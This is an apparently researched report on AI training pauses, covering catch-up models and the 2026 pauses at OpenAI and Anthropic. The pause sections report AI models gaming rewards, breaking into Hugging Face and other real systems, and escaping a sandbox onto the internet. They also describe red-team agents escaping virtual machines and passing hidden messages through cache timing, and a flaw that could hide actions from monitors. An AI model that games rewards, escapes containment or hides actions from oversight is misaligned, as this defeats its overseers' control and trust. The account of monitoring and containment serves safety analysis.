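To catch up fully, researchers would have to improve their methods without training large models, which may be difficult. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats algorithmic progress as the result of experiments that need compute. In its model, halving compute growth also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In an example based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, a compute slowdown moves the arrival of AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Other researchers dispute the link between compute and algorithmic progress,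 and think software could improve quickly without more chips.

The terms of the halt matter too. If it covers only training runs above a certain size, researchers could use the idle chips for thousands of small experiments. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a stricter halt in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. That would rule out experiments, but the AI Futures Project concedes that staff could still find cheaper ways to run models, and that companies might generate training data for later use.

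In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman questions the assumption that AI development would fully catch up after a halt. He asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been much weaker, compute alone can't replace years of experience. He expects a very large training run to go better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investors and talented staff, and gives researchers better AI tools for their own work. A halted lab would miss some of these benefits, so he considers full catch-up less realistic than the simple model suggests. He thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between resuming at the old rate and catching up completely, but doesn't know where.

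### Catching up without a jump

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, describes a more gradual kind of catch-up. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate software engineering to when it surpasses top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Compute quadruples each year, and research speed doubles because it rises with the square root of compute.

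A lab that pauses for a year at the start therefore resumes with its old capabilities but twice the research speed. If a milestone would have come in month $t_0$ without the pause, it now comes in month $t_p$, where

$$2^{t_p/12} = 2^{t_0/12} + 1$$

The first milestones arrive 12 months late. The last one arrives in month 23.2 instead of month 18, so the lab has recovered about seven of the 12 months. The chips-only row of the table shows almost the same delay, but this is a coincidence, because here the lab speeds up without ever jumping ahead. A one-year pause starting in month 12 would delay the last milestone by more than nine months, because the lab would have less time to catch up.

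Catching up can reduce the danger in this model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from an assumed 75%, even if safety research makes no progress during the pause. This is because the lab waits while its models are still fairly safe and then passes more quickly through the stages where they are dangerous. The same pause raises the probability if it begins after month 12.8. Gan assumes that each advance carries the same risk however fast it comes, which anyone who fears an overhang would reject. If risk rises disproportionately with speed, catching up could make an early pause harmful too. The 75% is a judgement that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

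### Rivals and secret restarts

Rivalry was the main reason the return to nuclear testing became a surge, and AI developers have many rivals. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading developers increasingly thought that progress might soon require a slowdown, but no lab could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. If one company or country broke a halt, the others would have a strong reason to restart at full speed, as the United States did in 1961.

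Rivals learn more from each other in AI than in nuclear weapons. Companies can train their models on the output of a competitor's better model, or steal the competitor's methods. A leader that stops therefore also slows down those behind it. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from the leader's work. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

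Two countries that agreed to a pause would also both keep adding chips during it, so the longer it lasted, the faster either could reach or pass the frozen frontier by secretly restarting. After two years, the follower in Gan's example needs 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. The monitoring needed to deter cheating therefore grows more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth, or after almost 32 months if monitoring is half as expensive. Plan A's pause would last five years. These figures depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. The nuclear moratorium did not have this problem, because bomb designers' means of production did not double every six months.

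### Backlog and readiness

The Soviet Union ended its halt with dozens of devices ready to test. An AI lab could also prepare a backlog of training data, code and plans for larger models. This backlog would cost little to store, and the lab could combine many ideas in a single training run instead of testing them one at a time.

But a backlog of ideas becomes less useful if nobody can test them. AI researchers might run out of untested changes they could trust, as American weapons designers had by 1961, because some improvements only work, or only become worthwhile, at large scale. If the halt allowed it, AI researchers could still test ideas on small models, which would give them an advantage over the weapons designers.

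AI companies would also find it easier to stay ready to restart because, like the Nevada test site, they have other work to do. A company that stops training can use most of the same chips to serve its customers, and the engineers who run the data centres would stay busy. The think tank IFP suggests moving both compute and staff from dangerous kinds of automated AI research to inference and new applications. This would preserve a good deal of capacity to restart, even if that wasn't the aim.

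Researchers who specialise in very large training runs are harder to keep, like the Los Alamos groups that lost people and morale when they had nothing to measure. A halt of a few months would probably drive few of them away, but during a halt of several years students might choose other fields, as Heninger expects.

### Rules that follow a halt

Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research both resumed with rules in place, and AI development would do the same under most serious proposals. The AI Futures Project regards a complete pause as a stopgap until the government can apply other limits, such as requiring companies to use 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), one of them is a speed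 limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Rules like these make a sudden jump less likely, but they have to account for the chips that companies bought during the pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab normally spends half its compute on improving its models. After a year's pause it would have four times as many chips, so it could progress at its old pace with only an eighth of its compute. A rule that restored the old share would let it catch up. A stricter rule that left 7.7% for this research from the start would extend the 18 months to 30.

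Stein-Perlman writes that a limit on training compute could also end suddenly if it expired, a court found it illegal, or the government repealed it after a rival country's breakthrough. He suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, so that little overhang builds up. Other writers worry that a short pause would instead turn into an indefinite ban, as they think has happened with human cloning, in which case AI development would not catch up at all.

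### Commercial demand

AI is closer in commercial value to recombinant DNA than to nuclear testing or gain-of-function research. Nuclear tests had no commercial market, and gain-of-function research depended heavily on public grants. But Genentech's founders raised money in 1976, before NIH had issued its guidelines, which suggests that a partial halt need not deter investors. Heninger's argument about hype may therefore not apply to a halt that leaves companies with products to sell. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

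AI companies, though, would enter a halt at a much larger scale than Genentech, which began with little money and no product. They already have paying customers, whose money would keep the supply of chips growing during a halt. Those customers might also slow the restart. By the end of a long halt, most of the chips would be serving them, and a company could use those chips for a giant training run only by cutting back paid services.

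## Training pauses at AI companies in 2026 and how work restarted

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their model training in 2026. Each company decides when its halt ends, so there is no lag between the end of a halt and the restart of work. More useful measures are how much work stopped, for how long, and on what terms it resumed.

Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results. The model often needs tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and it can misuse them. The last pause in the table affected pretraining, an earlier and usually longer stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset.

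| Company | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Perhaps five and a half weeks | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Not stated | Resumed by 31 August |
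| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed closed |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days from 20 September | Restarted on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Due to start in January 2027 |

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately when each piece of work could resume.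 It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August, while the company used smaller runs to check its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack on 21 July. If the hold began that day, it lasted 38 days. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, after the large run had restarted.

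Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's other research and its work on products for customers continued during the pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the release date is weak evidence of how fast training resumed. The company had paused some of Astra's own training and delayed parts of its release, so customers probably got the model later than they otherwise would have. Semafor reported that OpenAI would at first limit Astra to businesses, to give them time to fix weaknesses in their systems.

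### The 11-day pause in September

On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get out of its restricted environment and onto the internet. OpenAI then paused both RL training and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted both on 1 October.

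OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. To anyone relying on the company's public statements, the pause could have appeared to last twice as long as it did.

OpenAI kept some of its chips busy throughout the pause by having teams of AI agents attack its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the computing power used as vast. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them. They also found a way to pass messages between isolated tasks, by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

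OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. The models practise on a stored copy of part of the web, and agents may communicate only with other agents that the company has approved. OpenAI had built this "offline world" before the pause, and the model escaped from it in September. The company strengthened it before restarting training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would be.

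The company also uses large-scale attacks by its own agents as evidence when deciding whether training can proceed, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). That evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument about risk like those made by aviation and nuclear power companies. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It treated full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

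### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic found in July that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations run by outside partners. It paused these evaluations for unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that both had resumed. The post doesn't say when either pause began, so their lengths can't be calculated.

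Under new rules, outside evaluators must run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default and check the configuration before each one. Before starting, they should have the model look for weaknesses in its sandbox. They should also confirm beforehand that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around its limits. They must monitor each run in real time and stop it if the model goes beyond its instructions.

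Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks with their own tools and scoring, so a company can close one and keep training in the others. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company as saying it needed time to add live monitoring and strengthen the enclosures. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were awaiting human review and others a better version of the monitoring software.

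Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. The company had already paused some work in April, for reasons unrelated to the July incidents. It froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, after staff began producing environments faster than they could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and restored them only after fixing them.

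Anthropic also moved staff in the spring. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards. Axios mentions these moves in its report on the summer pauses, but Anthropic says they were part of an effort that began in early April, before the July incidents. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

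In February, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to game its rewards, so the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from a saved copy of the model. Weapons designers could not resume tests this way, and virologists could do so only partly, using frozen samples. An AI lab that keeps copies of its models loses little of its earlier work by stopping, so a short training pause is easy to reverse.

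### The pretraining delay in November

No incident prompted Anthropic's next halt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Dario Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

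Anthropic postponed pretraining that had not begun, like the work that Berg and colleagues asked scientists to defer in 1974. Small-scale internal research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

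Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This is the closest any of the companies has come to forecasting how much it will catch up, and it is plausible given how much researchers can test on small models. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if security and alignment are not good enough by January.

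Alongside the delay, Anthropic began testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, researchers may use the model for safety and security but not to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much the newest model speeds up research. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Losing all AI help for 14 days would therefore set researchers back by at most about seven days. The actual delay is probably much smaller because they can keep using older models. By the same reasoning, a 90-day wait would set them back by at most about 45 days for each new model.

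### Did work come back faster or larger?

Neither company has published how many training runs it did before and after a pause, or how much computing power they used, so nobody can calculate a rebound ratio. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the biggest run it had planned. It had planned that run before the pause ended, so the run was part of a backlog and doesn't show that the pause led to more training than there would otherwise have been.

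OpenAI's figures do allow a rough estimate of how much its new conditions slowed it down. The company now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It puts the overhead at about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. RL uses a lot of inference because the model has to generate every attempt at a task. With the same number of chips, OpenAI could therefore do only

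$$\frac{1}{1.2} \approx 0.83$$

times as much of this work as it could without monitoring.

New chips would have made up a small part of that. If compute quadruples each year, as in the earlier calculation of a one-year halt, it grows by about 5.5% in two weeks. OpenAI would then have restarted with enough compute for about 88% (1.055/1.2) of its former monitored work. This suggests that work resumed at a slightly slower pace, without a surge.

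The estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI already monitored its riskiest runs before July, so some of the 20% was not new. OpenAI could also have taken chips from other projects. In the other direction, the figure leaves out the computing power OpenAI now reserves for attacks on its own systems and the time engineers spend moving work into more secure environments.

Over time, the monitoring could reduce training more than the pause did. An overhead that removes a sixth of the work loses two weeks of training every 12 weeks, as much as a complete two-week stop, for as long as the rule lasts. To make up a two-week stop within three months, a lab would have to do about 15% more training than planned, despite the monitoring overhead.

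The models did not necessarily end up worse. Anthropic's April freeze removed flawed tasks from training, and a model may learn more from fewer good tasks than from a larger set that rewards cheating, a gain that a count of training runs would not measure.

### Why a capability index cannot settle it

Another approach would be to look for the pauses in a measure of what models can do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the best model's score has lately risen by about 15 points a year. Even if a two-week pause stopped all progress and developers made up none of it, the loss would be only

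$$15 \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

Epoch re-estimates the scores as new results come in, and the same model's score has differed by several tenths of a point between editions. A loss of 0.6 points would be very hard to distinguish from those changes.

| Halt | Length | Largest loss on the index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI, summer | 14 days | 0.6 points |
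| Anthropic, pretraining | 6 weeks | 1.7 points |

The index's second weakness is that it rises only when a company releases a better model, not as training progresses, so even the six-week delay may be harder to detect than it looks. If a lab released a new model every three months, each would add nearly four points on average. A two-week pause might delay one of those jumps by two weeks, which would look like an ordinary schedule change. It might also not delay the release at all, if the company shortened its testing to keep to its plan.

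The best score can also come from any company, so it still rises if OpenAI slows down while Anthropic or Google releases a stronger model. A better test would compare one company's internal results at the same stage of training before and after a pause, using the same amount of compute. The labs have such results but have not published them for this purpose.

### What outsiders could check

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that made them. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical piece from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its own security is good enough.

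The one stronger piece of evidence for the delay is a filing from 26 October. In it, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing does not show how much progress the company gave up.

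Independent evaluators have seen a little more of OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Their review concerned security, so it would not have shown how much training OpenAI did after 1 October.

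The pauses also gave rivals no reason to stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, around the time it had originally planned to start pretraining the next one. Customers could keep getting better models from a company whose future training was on hold because the new releases came from earlier work.

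*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company led by three months, a six-week delay would halve its lead unless it made up the lost time. A company acting alone therefore has good reason to keep its pauses short and, after each pause, to train as fast as its new rules allow.
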